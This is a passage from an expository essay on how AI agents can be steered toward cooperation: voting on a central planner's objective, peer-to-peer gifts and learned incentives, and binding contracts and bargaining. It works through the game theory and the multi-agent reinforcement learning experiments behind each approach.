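| Owner 2 | Product | Worst-off | Sum |
| Owner 3 | Worst-off | Sum | Product |

The sum beats the product, the product beats the worst-off formula, and the worst-off formula beats the sum, each by two votes to one. If the chair starts with the sum against the product, the sum wins and then loses to the worst-off formula. The chair can make the sum or the product win instead by starting with a different pair.

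The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method based on rankings avoids all such problems. He considered methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He required that the group prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, and that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. Only a dictatorship, in which one voter's preferences decide, always meets both conditions.

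Some votes on objectives can still work despite Arrow's theorem. If the options lie along a line, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting doesn't produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The apple game's objectives lie on such a line, from maximising the total to maximising what the worst-off agent gets, and Koster and colleagues found no cycles in their simulated tournament.

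Another way out is to use more information than rankings. According to *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), the sum becomes possible if one can compare the sizes of different people's gains, and the worst-off formula if one can compare how well off they are. Somebody then has to decide how to make those comparisons.

### Majorities, minorities and the limits of a vote

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They consider the problem less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, as in real income distributions. A majority of rich players might choose differently.

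Their planner has some built-in protection. It doesn't receive players' names or histories, so it can't learn a rule such as never paying Player 2. But it does receive the number of coins each player started with, and the planner trained on selfish players used this to neglect the head player. The head player could respond by withholding most of the group's coins, but a minority with little to withhold would not have that leverage.

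Koster and colleagues suggest that designers could add protections for minorities to the planner's objective, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments. Zhang and colleagues leave the voting method open partly to avoid simple majority rule, and they list fair representation of minority views as an unsolved problem. Somebody has to choose the protections before the vote, and the protections would do little if a majority could remove them.

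Mökander and Schroeder raise objections that would remain even if everyone agreed on the goal. They imagine a state that uses AI to minimize economic inequality by continually testing tax policies on its citizens. The system works as intended, but it pushes aside other values such as individual freedom, and it replaces people's sense of what they owe each other with calculation. It also treats citizens as experimental subjects and shapes their preferences. Shaping preferences complicates any scheme with repeated votes, because the planner influences voters between elections. Mökander and Schroeder add that majority rule doesn't fully solve these problems, since those who lose a vote may experience the result as another impersonal force.

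They also see a benefit in the AI planner's need for an explicit objective, which people can examine and debate, whereas an ordinary tax code may never state its aims so clearly. Koster and colleagues reply to worries about "AI government" by describing Democratic AI as a way to discover policies, with elected representatives deciding whether to use them. This answer works well for national taxation but less well for a market of software agents, where a private operator may adopt the planner's rules without consulting any elected body.

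### When AI agents vote on behalf of people

Zhang and colleagues let AI agents vote, which raises the question of whose preferences those votes express. If each agent has one vote, an owner can gain influence by running more copies. Giving each owner one vote instead removes that advantage, but it requires establishing who owns each agent. Outsiders, such as the customers of the ten sales agents in the earlier example, might still have no say.

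Koster and colleagues' virtual players offer some evidence on how well software can vote on people's behalf. The preprint compares virtual and human votes for the learned rule against each of three standard rules, at five levels of inequality. The virtual players preferred the learned rule in all 15 comparisons, and people preferred it in 14. The exception was the comparison with the liberal egalitarian rule under the greatest inequality, where the learned rule won 51.3% of virtual votes but only 43.5% of human ones. When everyone started equal, the learned rule won 51.9% of virtual votes against the liberal egalitarian rule and 64.5% of human ones. The virtual players were good enough for training, but using them in place of human voters would have produced the wrong winner in one case.

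An agent could also misreport what its owner wants. Suppose three owners want the planner to put a weight of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on total reward, and the system takes the average, 0.5. The first owner's agent can report 0 and pull the average down to 0.43. Using the median would defeat this exaggeration, since the median would stay at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work whether their framework can encourage honest reports.

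Even an honest vote for total welfare does not settle the scale of each agent's rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, mutual cooperation gives the highest total, at 3 + 3 = 6. If A's owner multiplies all of A's rewards by 10, mutual cooperation gives 33, but A defecting while B cooperates gives 40. A planner that maximizes the sum would now encourage A to exploit B, although nothing about the agents' situation has changed. A planner that maximizes the product would still favour mutual cooperation, at 90 against 0. A vote on the objective therefore has to cover how the planner measures the agents' rewards as well as how it combines them.

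In the simplest arrangement, people would vote on the objective and their agents would act under the resulting rules. Votes could be infrequent, so people's slowness would matter less than it does in individual trades. But an owner who lost the vote would still have to accept the planner's transfers, unless the system let that owner's agents leave.

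## The case for gifts and incentives between peers

A vote on the planner's objective still binds the owners who lose. If agents reward each other directly, there is no group objective to vote on. Each agent keeps the goal its owner gave it and rewards others for conduct that serves it. A warehouse robot that needs a clear aisle could reward another robot for waiting, and neither owner would have to accept a formula that weighs one owner's deliveries against the other's.

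With peer incentives, there is also no central controller to train or obey. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, reject training all agents on a shared reward because it scales poorly to large populations and self-interested parties may not adopt it. Wang and colleagues object that a supervisor who changes the agents' rewards needs the power to make them care about the total. A peer needs only a channel for sending reward and can decide when to use it.

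### Who pays for a gift

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) defined a gift as reward that an agent receives as the direct and immediate effect of another agent's deliberate action. They added a gift action to the agents' existing actions, and the agents learned when to use it through ordinary reinforcement learning.

Lupu and Precup tested three rules for gifts. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver loses exactly what it gives. Under the fixed-budget rule, each agent starts every episode (one complete play of the game) with 40 units that it can give away but not keep. Under the replenishable-budget rule, an agent starts with nothing to give and gains one unit to give away for every two apples it collects. Both budgets add new reward to the system, and Lupu and Precup compare the fixed one to a government paying companies to adopt green technology. Whoever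 sets the budget therefore keeps some central control over the incentive layer.

The test was Harvest, a game in which ten agents collect apples worth 1 each. Apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so once agents strip an area, it stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps.

Without gifts, the agents over-harvested from about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500 before they recovered, and the two budgeted forms of gifting made no difference. With zero-sum gifts, the agents had only a brief dip and reached their best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. In every version, the agents still learned to harvest sustainably by knocking each other out of the game often enough to reduce competition, but those with zero-sum gifts began doing so earlier. The experiment shows that gifts can speed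 up learning, but not that agents rewarded each other for restraint.

### Why a gift leaves the reason to defect in place

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, suppose A can give B 1.5 at the same time as it moves. B's payoffs are as follows.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 | 4 |
| A cooperates and gives 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| A defects | 0 | 1 |
| A defects and gives 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

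B gains 1 by defecting in every row, because it receives the gift whatever it does. The transfer of 1.5 that made cooperation dominant depended on both agents' moves. A could wait and pay only if B cooperates. But in a game played once, A gains nothing by paying after B has moved, so B has no reason to expect the money unless a binding contract requires A to pay.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for zero-sum gifts in games played once. An agent that gives a gift always ends up with less than if it had made the same move and given nothing, so giving is strictly dominated. In any Nash equilibrium without randomized moves, then, no agent gives a gift, and the moves form an equilibrium of the original game. Repeated games can gain new equilibria, such as one in which an agent cooperates only while it keeps receiving gifts.

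When a game has more than one equilibrium, gifts can still affect which one learning agents reach. Wang and colleagues used a Stag Hunt in which two agents get 2 each if both hunt, and an agent that forages always gets 1. An agent that hunts alone gets −2, −6 or −10, depending on the version. The game has two equilibria, one where both agents hunt and one where both forage. At −6, hunting has a higher expected reward than foraging only if the other agent hunts more than seven times in eight, so agents that start out unsure what the other will do tend to learn to forage.

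The table gives the share of 1,024 training runs that ended with all agents hunting.

| Version of Stag Hunt | Without gifts | With gifts of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lone hunter gets −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Lone hunter gets −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Lone hunter gets −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| −6, four agents | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| −6, ten rounds in a row | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most when agents lost the most by hunting alone, and did slight harm when they lost little. Even with gifts, more than three quarters of the runs in each version ended in the worse equilibrium.

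Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to early gifts making hunting less risky, since a gift of 10 turns a lone hunter's −6 into 4. This can't be the full explanation in a game played once. The recipient gets the gift whether it hunts or forages, so the average payoff of both moves rises equally. The improvement must therefore come from how the algorithms learn from experience.

### Learning to Incentivize Others

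An ordinary learning algorithm looks for actions that raise its reward within an episode, so it has trouble discovering what gifts are good for. Like a planner's bonus, a gift pays off only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later. Yang and colleagues designed an agent called LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others) that takes this delay into account. Training repeats four steps:

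1. Each agent has an incentive function, a neural network separate from the one that chooses its moves. The network receives what the agent observes and what the other agents did, and produces a reward for each of them. Rewards run from 0 to a cap of 2 or 3, so an agent can pay others but can't fine them.
2. Each recipient adds these payments to its reward from the environment and adjusts its behaviour to increase the sum.
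3. The agents play another episode with their adjusted behaviour.
4. Each giver estimates how different payments would have changed its own environment reward in the new episode, by way of what the recipients learned. It adjusts its incentive function to raise that reward, minus a cost for the payments it made.

Leaving out the cost, the giver follows the gradient

Σⱼ (∇ₛθⱼ)ᵀ ∇ⱼJ

where θⱼ stands for recipient j's parameters after its learning step, J is the giver's own expected environment reward, and ∇ₛ and ∇ⱼ are slopes with respect to the giver's incentive settings and the recipient's parameters. The formula has the same form as the one for Baumann and colleagues' planner, but with the giver's own reward in place of total welfare.

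In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this self-interested rule is enough to produce cooperation between two LIO agents. Yang and colleagues use the same negative payoffs as Christoffersen and colleagues (−1 each if both cooperate, −2 each if both defect, and 0 against −3 if only one defects). B learns to cooperate more if A's reward for cooperation is at least 1 higher than its reward for defection. A gains 2 whenever B cooperates, whether A cooperates (−1 instead of −3) or defects (0 instead of −2), so A's learning always raises the reward for cooperation and lowers the reward for defection. B learns to reward A in the same way, and Yang and colleagues prove that these mutual rewards lead both agents to cooperate when they follow exact gradients.

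The payments often cost the agents almost nothing. The cost enters only the objective of the incentive function, so the part of the agent that chooses moves learns as if it had paid nothing. Yang and colleagues set the weight of the cost to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to 0.0001 in Cleanup, a larger game. They found the weight hard to set, because a high cost drives payments to zero before the agents have learned what effect payments have. On a real platform, somebody would have to supply this extra reward, as with the budgets in Harvest.

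LIO also requires a lot of information. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) describes it as relying on full observability. Yang and colleagues tested a decentralized version, in which each agent estimates the others' behaviour from their past moves, but the giver must still know what the recipient observes and what rewards it gets. Competing firms would probably not share this information about their agents.

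### Escape Room and Cleanup

Yang and colleagues tested LIO in a game called Escape Room. An agent that leaves through a door gets 10 points, but the door opens only while another agent pulls a lever, and the agent pulling it loses 1 point. The best possible total is 9 with two agents, and 8 with three agents when two must pull. Ordinary learners stayed put or rushed to the closed door, and their total was negative. Learners with an added gift action sometimes solved the game, but results varied widely across 20 runs. LIO agents came close to the best total with both two and three agents. The decentralized version of LIO also succeeded, but more slowly.

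In Cleanup, two agents each get a reward of 1 for every apple they collect, and apples stop growing if too much waste builds up in a river. While one agent leaves the apples to clean the river, the other can collect them. Ordinary learners learned to clean, but then competed for the apples. With LIO, one agent specialized in cleaning, while the other collected nearly all the apples and gave the cleaner rewards. Their combined reward approached that of agents trained centrally to maximize the joint reward.

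Agents in Cleanup sometimes paid for the wrong actions. Yang and colleagues tested a trained collector with scripted partners. For most of the first 35,000 training episodes, it paid much more for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes it also paid for misses, perhaps because the partner it trained with no longer missed and it had stopped learning the difference. In one run, an agent that had been cleaning reliably stopped for a while, which Yang and colleagues attribute to payments for the wrong actions.

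These results are good evidence that self-interested agents can find an efficient division of labour without anyone assigning the roles. They are weaker evidence about how the agents share the gains. In the two-agent Escape Room, one agent gets 10 and the other gets −1 plus whatever the first agent gives it, up to 2 per step.

### When only one agent can pay

Yang and colleagues also paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The LIO agent rewarded the ordinary learner for cooperating while defecting itself. The joint reward settled near −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation and −4 for mutual defection.

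A LIO agent gains 2 by getting its partner to cooperate, but it loses 1 by cooperating itself unless its partner gives it a reward of more than 1. An ordinary learner can't give rewards, so the LIO agent has no incentive to cooperate with it. Two LIO agents cooperate because each can reward the other, so mutual cooperation depends on both having this ability.

Whether the ordinary learner was worse off than under mutual defection depends on what the payments are worth. Before payments, it gets −3 and the LIO agent gets 0. If the payments are only a training signal, the ordinary learner's owner ends up with −3, which is worse than the −2 from mutual defection. If they are money, a payment of 1.5 would leave that owner with −1.5, which is better than mutual defection but worse than the −1 from mutual cooperation. Charging the LIO agent for its payments wouldn't make the result equal either.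 A payment just above 1 is enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the ordinary learner. That would leave the LIO agent with about −1 and the ordinary learner with about −2, so the LIO agent would keep nearly all of the improvement over mutual defection.

A second experiment fixed each agent's role in Escape Room. Only the LIO agent could leave through the door, and only the ordinary learner could pull the lever. Their total reward came close to the maximum of 9. But the ordinary learner's average reward, including incentives, was below 0, and it could have had 0 by staying put. Yang and colleagues explain that the incentives didn't have to keep offsetting the penalty for pulling the lever. Once the ordinary learner had come to favour the lever, it explored less and less, so it might keep pulling even when that left it worse off than staying put.

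Recipients in these experiments cannot reject a reward from another agent, even though it changes what they learn to do and the lever-puller would have done better without it. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some incentives, depending on how the giver behaves. They leave open how to stop an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others.

### Gifts that depend on what others do

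One response to exploitation is to make an agent's generosity depend on how others treat it. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, built an agent called LASE that gives away a share of its own reward, so that its gifts are zero-sum. "Empathy" here refers to a calculation of how helpful another agent has been. With two agents, A's gift to B is the following share of A's reward:

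(value to A of B's move − value A expected) ÷ (value of B's best move for A − value of B's worst)

If the result is negative, A gives nothing. Suppose B's move is worth 10 to A, B's only alternative was worth 2, and A thought both equally likely. A expected 6, so it gives B (10 − 6) ÷ 8, or half, of its reward. If A had been certain that B would help, the gift would be zero, so the formula, taken literally, rewards only behaviour that is better than A expected. Gifts still continued to the end of training in the experiments, presumably because the predictions were never perfect.

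LASE agents earned higher total rewards than LIO agents across four games. In a version of Cleanup with four LASE agents, one did all the cleaning and collected no apples, and the other three shared their reward with it. Kong and colleagues also tested four agents that each maximized the group's total reward. These agents collected more overall, but two of them got almost nothing. On an equality score where 1 means equal rewards, the LASE group scored about 0.80 and the group of total-maximizing agents scored about 0.50. Maximizing the total also neglected individuals in one run of the Coin Game.

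LASE also protects the giver. When Kong and colleagues placed it with one scripted agent that always cleaned and another that always collected apples, it gave more to the cleaner. Recipients don't get the same protection. With three ordinary learners as partners, LASE's gifts induced one to clean while LASE and the other two collected apples. Kong and colleagues leave open what would happen if agents could refuse gifts.

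Repeated interaction is another way to make payments depend on conduct. In *History Matters* (2026), two learning agents took turns having the chance to help each other. They never helped without payments, but learned to cooperate fully when they could transfer money.

*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) compares zero-sum gifts with a reciprocal protocol called MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange). An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its neighbour a token that adds 1 to the neighbour's reward. If the neighbour, counting the token, is also doing at least as well as it expected, it sends back a reward of 1, and otherwise a penalty of 1. An agent that defects against a cooperator can therefore lose some of what it gained.

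In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the best version of MATE reached mutual cooperation in over 87% of rounds. Agents that could give zero-sum gifts soon stopped giving and ended up defecting, as did agents with no incentives. The comparison is somewhat unfair to gifts, because the agents could see each other's previous moves but not each other's decisions to give. The exact figures may also not carry over to other agents, because these were simulated quantum circuits, which did worse than an ordinary neural network in a separate test on Harvest.

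MATE has no central planner, but somebody has to write the protocol and set the token's size. Most peer-incentive methods are sensitive to the reward, according to *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. For example, a token of 1 can offset a gain of 1 from defecting but would do little against a gain of 10. An extension called MEDIATE lets the agents agree on a common token size. In experiments by Kölle and colleagues, the agents settled on about 0.7 and cooperated in 73% to 83% of rounds. Both versions rely on honest replies. An agent that ignored the protocol could penalize every neighbour that sent it a token, because sending a penalty doesn't reduce the sender's own reward.

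### Gifts whose giver is hidden

Reciprocity is harder when agents can't tell who helped them, or whether anyone did. Malenfant and Richards (2025) studied this in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using a gift that is an object rather than a reward. Two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors open. To get the larger reward, the first agent has to drop the key after using it. Each agent sees only the squares around it, so one that finds the key doesn't know whether the other has already used it and left it there.

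Neither agent loses anything by dropping the key once its own door is open, yet all nine learning algorithms Malenfant and Richards tried opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. Simple learners succeeded much more often when they also received a record of their own last action, which let them connect dropping the key with the later reward, but their success rate still varied a lot. A correction that accounts for how an agent's own learning affects the shared reward made the results steadier, but it requires the agent to know beforehand which part of its reward is shared.

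If learning is this difficult when the agents' interests agree, hidden gifts should be at least as hard to sustain when those interests conflict. Malenfant and Richards point out that an agent that can't see others' help can't easily tell whether that help will continue. A platform that concealed who sent each payment could weaken reciprocity between its agents without changing their rewards.

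## The case for contracts that every party can refuse

The case for contracts is that an incentive is legitimate when every agent it affects, or the agent's owner, has agreed to it. Each party can refuse a contract, but players under a planner can't refuse a tax, and in the experiments with LIO, an ordinary learner couldn't refuse the rewards that taught it to pull a lever at a loss. If B would have got 1 without the contract and accepts an offer that leaves it with 3, nobody has sacrificed B for the good of the group.

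Like gifts, contracts don't require a shared objective. A robot that earns points for speed and a robot that earns points for saving power can agree on a payment for giving way, as long as both value what they are paid in. Each only compares the offer with what it would get by refusing. This comparison also avoids the problem of scale that a vote for total welfare leaves unsolved. If A's owner multiplies every reward A receives by 10, including payments, A will accept and refuse the same contracts as before.

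### How formal contracting works

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes a design called formal contracting. It is an earlier version of the paper that the transfer of 1.5 came from. Before the game, one agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if every other agent accepts it. In the general version, a contract can set a payment for every state of the environment and every combination of actions, as long as the payments add up to zero.

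Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this longer game reaches the highest possible total welfare. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of plans in which no agent can gain by changing its own plan at any point in the game, even at points that the plans never reach. This rules out empty threats. B can't credibly threaten to refuse an offer that would leave it better off, because once the offer was made, B would do better by accepting.

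The theorem needs three main assumptions, besides the assumption that nobody can break a contract:

- Every agent observes the whole state of the environment, and payments can depend on everything that happens.
- The contract space, meaning the set of contracts an agent may propose, is rich enough to include any zero-sum payments up to a large limit.
- Only one agent makes proposals.

The proof works backwards from the decision to accept. Each agent accepts any contract that leaves it with more than its fallback, the reward it expects if the deal fails. Because the payments add up to zero, the proposer's reward is the total reward minus what the others get. The proposer can therefore get at most the highest possible total minus the others' fallbacks.

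A suitable contract gets the proposer as close to that amount as it likes. The contract fines any agent that departs from the best joint plan, and the fine is larger than anything the agent could gain by departing, so following the plan is dominant. It then adds side payments that leave each of the other agents slightly above its fallback. No equilibrium can have a lower total, because the proposer could then earn more by offering this contract instead. The proposer therefore maximizes total welfare while seeking only its own reward, because it collects everything above the others' fallbacks.

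*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to agents that see only part of their environment. Contracts no longer guarantee full efficiency in this setting, but a richer contract space still leads to higher welfare. The drawback is that learning agents have more contracts to explore.

### MOCA: learning to play before learning to sign

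Learning agents face a further difficulty, because a contract is worth accepting only once the agents know how to behave under it. Early in training, an agent that accepts a contract with the 1.5 transfer still defects about as often as before, and it pays the transfer when it does. It may learn to refuse every contract before it discovers the benefits of a good one.

Christoffersen and colleagues deal with this through a training method called MOCA (Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning). In the first phase, the system imposes a randomly drawn contract on the agents in each episode, and they learn to play with the contract as part of their input. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they would learn to defect when a defector must pay 0.4 and to cooperate when a defector must pay 1.5. In the second phase, the system freezes this behaviour and trains the agents to propose, accept and refuse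 contracts. By then, the rewards an agent gets under a contract reflect what the contract is worth to it.

Christoffersen and colleagues compared MOCA with gifting, separate training and joint training. In separate training, each agent learned from its own reward, without contracts or gifts. In joint training, a single controller chose every agent's actions to maximize their total reward. The tests included one-shot dilemmas and longer games about traffic, pollution and a shared resource.

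Agents trained with MOCA generally achieved higher totals than separately trained agents or agents with gifts, though not in every comparison. This fits the finding that an unconditional gift leaves the reason to defect in place. The paper shows the results as bar charts without giving the figures in the text, so they support a rough ranking better than an exact margin.

Joint training should be the hardest alternative to beat. A controller that chooses everyone's actions has no conflicting incentives to overcome, so in principle contracts can at best match it. In practice, the controller has to search a much larger set of options. If four agents have eight possible moves each, it chooses among 4,096 combinations at every step. But contracts can also fall short of the best total reward if none of the available ones reward the right conduct.

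### What the proposer and the designer control

Under the theorem's assumptions, the proposer keeps the whole gain from cooperation, because the other agents can only accept or refuse, and a rational agent accepts anything slightly better than its fallback. Everyone has consented and nobody is worse off, but one party has decided how to divide that gain.

The efficiency result can fail if a second agent is also allowed to make proposals. Christoffersen and colleagues give a counterexample in which two proposers end up with less than the best total. The proof relied on one agent collecting everything above the others' fallbacks. With two proposers, each may gain more by enlarging its own share than by enlarging the total.

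The proposer also has less power in the experiments than in the theorem. In the longer games, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers designed the payment by hand and the proposer chooses only its size. In their version of Harvest, an agent pays the others when it takes an apple from a sparse patch. In Cleanup, the others pay an agent for removing waste. Designing these payments required knowing that sparse patches and waste were the source of the trouble, and working that out may be most of the difficulty in a new environment.

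Limiting which contracts are allowed can protect the parties other than the proposer. If the only permitted contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a penalty for defecting, neither agent pays the other when both cooperate, so the proposer can't claim more than the other agent. A platform that publishes a menu of permitted contracts therefore influences what agents can agree on and how they share the gains, even if it never proposes a contract.

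### Promises that take effect without consent

In *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), the economists Jackson and Wilkie studied games in which every player can make binding promises of payment before play starts. They found that the outcome is not always efficient, even when players know everything about the game and promises cost nothing to write.

Promises can lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose A and B each promise to pay the other 1.5 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. If only A cooperates, B pays A 1.5, the same transfer that made cooperation dominant before.

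Whether such promises last depends on what each player could secure by being the only one to make them. In a two-player game, an outcome can last only if both players get at least that amount. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A could commit to defecting and pay B slightly more than 1 to cooperate, which would leave A with almost 3. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so it meets this condition. But if a lone defector earned 5 instead of 4, each player could secure almost 4 this way. Mutual cooperation could not last then, because the players' combined payoff is never more than 6, too little to give both of them that much.

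*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows how a promise can work as a threat. Its example is a lopsided version of Chicken in which the highest total payoff is 3, when A swerves and B goes straight. In the second column of payoffs below, A has promised to pay B 20 only in that outcome. The last column adds a promise by B to pay A 20 if A goes straight and B swerves.

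| Outcome | No promises | A promises 20 | Both promise 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A swerves, B goes straight | 1, 2 | −19, 22 | −19, 22 |
| A goes straight, B swerves | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 22, −20 |
| Both go straight | −10, −10 | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

A's promise makes swerving so expensive that going straight becomes A's dominant strategy. B then does best by swerving, so A gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20. Total welfare falls from 3 to 2. If both make such a promise at the same time, going straight is dominant for both and they crash.

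B could not refuse A's seemingly generous promise. According to *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012), the economists Ellingsen and Paltseva extended Jackson and Wilkie's model with a stage in which players decide whether to sign the contracts on offer. Geffner and colleagues consider a similar safeguard, a vote held after the promises are made, in which any player can cancel all of them. With this veto, the game has an equilibrium with the highest total welfare whenever that total can be divided so that every player does better than in an equilibrium of the original game.

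Geffner and colleagues consider the veto unrealistic because it lets players cancel each other's binding promises. But a veto seems easy to provide on a platform whose software activates a contract only after everyone has signed. Their own proposal suits settings without such software. Players make small, capped promises over many rounds, which continue only while everyone agrees. Promises already made remain binding after the rounds stop.

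Their example is a game in which both players get 0 if they both choose option 1 and −2 each if their choices differ. If both choose option 2, A gets 10 and B gets −3. Option 2 has the higher total, but B would never choose it. A therefore promises B 1 in each of six rounds, payable only if both choose option 2, so that A would get 4 and B would get 3. If either player departs from this pattern, the other stops the process and both choose option 1. Because promises are capped at 1 per round, no single round of promises can give a player reason to abandon option 1, so the threat to return to option 1 remains credible.

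Geffner and colleagues prove that this method can achieve any division of the highest total that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium, provided that equilibrium is robust to small changes in payoffs. In one of their examples, the original equilibrium is worth 5 to each player but isn't robust. A can destroy it with a single tiny promise, after which A gets at least 9 and B gets about 2.

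The theorem doesn't show that players will find an efficient outcome, or how they will divide the gain. Geffner and colleagues suggest fixing a default for players who can't agree, such as splitting the gain equally or in proportion to what each player had before. These defaults can favour different players, so whoever picks the default has some of the power that the proposer has in formal contracting.

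### Sharing a fixed part of every reward

Contracts that depend on particular actions take work to write and check. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose a simpler kind, in which agents commit once, before the game, to give each other a fixed share of whatever they earn. The researchers then calculate the smallest share that makes cooperation a dominant strategy.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose A and B each give the other 30% of their reward. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 2.8 by defecting, which is 70% of A's reward of 4. If B defects, A gets 1.2 by cooperating, which is 30% of B's reward of 4, and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is dominant because A does better by cooperating in both cases. At 25% A would be indifferent, so the agents can keep up to three quarters of their own rewards before defecting becomes the better choice. Willis and colleagues call this maximum share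 the self-interest level, and a high level means a dilemma is easy to resolve.

When all agents exchange the same share of their earnings, it can be much harder to give each one a reason to contribute in a large group. Suppose the fund in the investment game from Democratic AI is divided equally, and each player splits the share it gives away evenly among the others. With four players, each could keep up to 40% of its earnings and still have a reason to contribute. With a hundred players, each could keep only 1.6%, because a player that kept more would receive too little of the benefit from its own contribution.

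Willis and colleagues also let each agent give different shares to different recipients, and find that the difficulty then doesn't always grow with the number of agents. For example, if each robot in a ring can delay only the next one, it needs a stake only in that robot's reward, however long the ring is.

The enforcer of these contracts needs less power to observe conduct, since it only has to know what each agent earned. But somebody has to calculate the shares from figures for everyone's payoffs. An agent that expects to earn far more than the others might also refuse an equal exchange, because it could give away more than it gains from cooperating.

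### Coasean bargaining by AI agents

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and its neighbour could settle their conflict by private agreement, without a regulator. In practice, finding the affected people, negotiating with them and enforcing the result often costs more than the deal is worth. Economists call these expenses transaction costs.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI agents could cut these costs enough to replace much central rule-making. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. If a child has asthma, the family's agent can ask a high price for letting diesel trucks use their street. A delivery company's agent then pays the fee or chooses another route, and in an emergency the agents can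 drop the price to zero. A regulator would need a general rule about trucks and wouldn't know which streets or trips mattered most.

One problem is the holdout, who demands an absurd price because the deal can't go ahead without them. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer could form a bargaining club. Each would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would turn the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He claims that honesty would be the best strategy because everyone gets the same price.

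This holds only if an owner's own entry can't raise that price. Suppose three owners would each accept 10, and the club asks for the sum of their entries and splits it equally. An owner who enters 40 instead of 10 raises the total from 30 to 60 and everyone's payment from 10 to 20, as long as the developer still agrees.

Krier offers two further remedies. Owners who name very high prices would pay a recurring fee based on those prices, and any coalition that blocked a project would compensate the people who lost out. These might well discourage extortion. But an owner who must pay for refusing no longer has a free choice, and a determined holdout wouldn't voluntarily join a scheme that charged the fee, so somebody would have to impose it.

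Krier concedes that bargaining can't decide who starts with which rights. If residents have a right to clean air, the truck company pays them, but if the company has a right to pollute, they pay the company. He also notes that a poor farmer might sell a right cheaply just to get cash. Krier leaves these starting positions to existing law and democratic politics, and he expects the state to enforce contracts and prohibit catastrophic risks. For questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would give everyone an equal vote regardless of wealth. His proposal removes many detailed rules, but a central authority still decides what each party has if no deal is reached.

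Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) share some of Krier's optimism. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, they propose that agents negotiate access, credit and payment for copyrighted works. They count about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026, but their prominent examples involve large publishers and music companies. Agents could open this market to individual creators by making negotiation less expensive.

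But Jurcys and Fenwick also expect bargaining agents to fail in new ways, through miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They propose three layers of supervision: legal rules at the base, technical controls on the agents, and oversight of the market as a whole. Their claim is more modest than Krier's, because they still see a need for central rules even when transaction costs fall.

A reader commenting on Krier's essay raises a different objection, that some transaction costs are useful. Employers can partly judge an applicant's interest by the effort put into a job application, but they lose this signal once AI can write tailored applications with almost no effort. Bargaining agents could likewise flood each other with offers that their owners hardly care about.

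### Deals between two parties and deals that bind everyone

Consent is easiest to defend when a deal affects only the parties to it. If one robot pays another to wait in an empty aisle, only those two need to agree. But two sellers' agents can also agree to keep prices high, and their customers would have no more say than under the planner for the ten sales agents. Easier bargaining also makes such deals easier, so the collusion that Jurcys and Fenwick expect is a problem for the argument from consent as well as for efficiency.

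Formal contracting requires every agent in the game to accept, which stops agents from free-riding on a smaller coalition. In the investment game with equal division, suppose four players start with 10 coins each. If three agree to contribute everything, their fund grows from 30 to 48 and all four players get 12. The fourth player also keeps its original 10 coins and ends up with 22, compared with 16 if all four contribute, so it prefers to stay out. If its refusal would cancel the whole contract, it would end up with only 10 by refusing, so it signs.

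The same rule gives each party a veto, so contracts become harder to pass as the group grows. If each agent has a 1% chance of refusing, through error or stubbornness, a contract among ten agents passes about 90% of the time, but one among a hundred passes about 37% of the time. A platform could let 90 of the hundred bind the other ten, but those ten would then be in the same position as owners who lose a vote on a planner's objective.

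## Whether a central planner is a single point of failure

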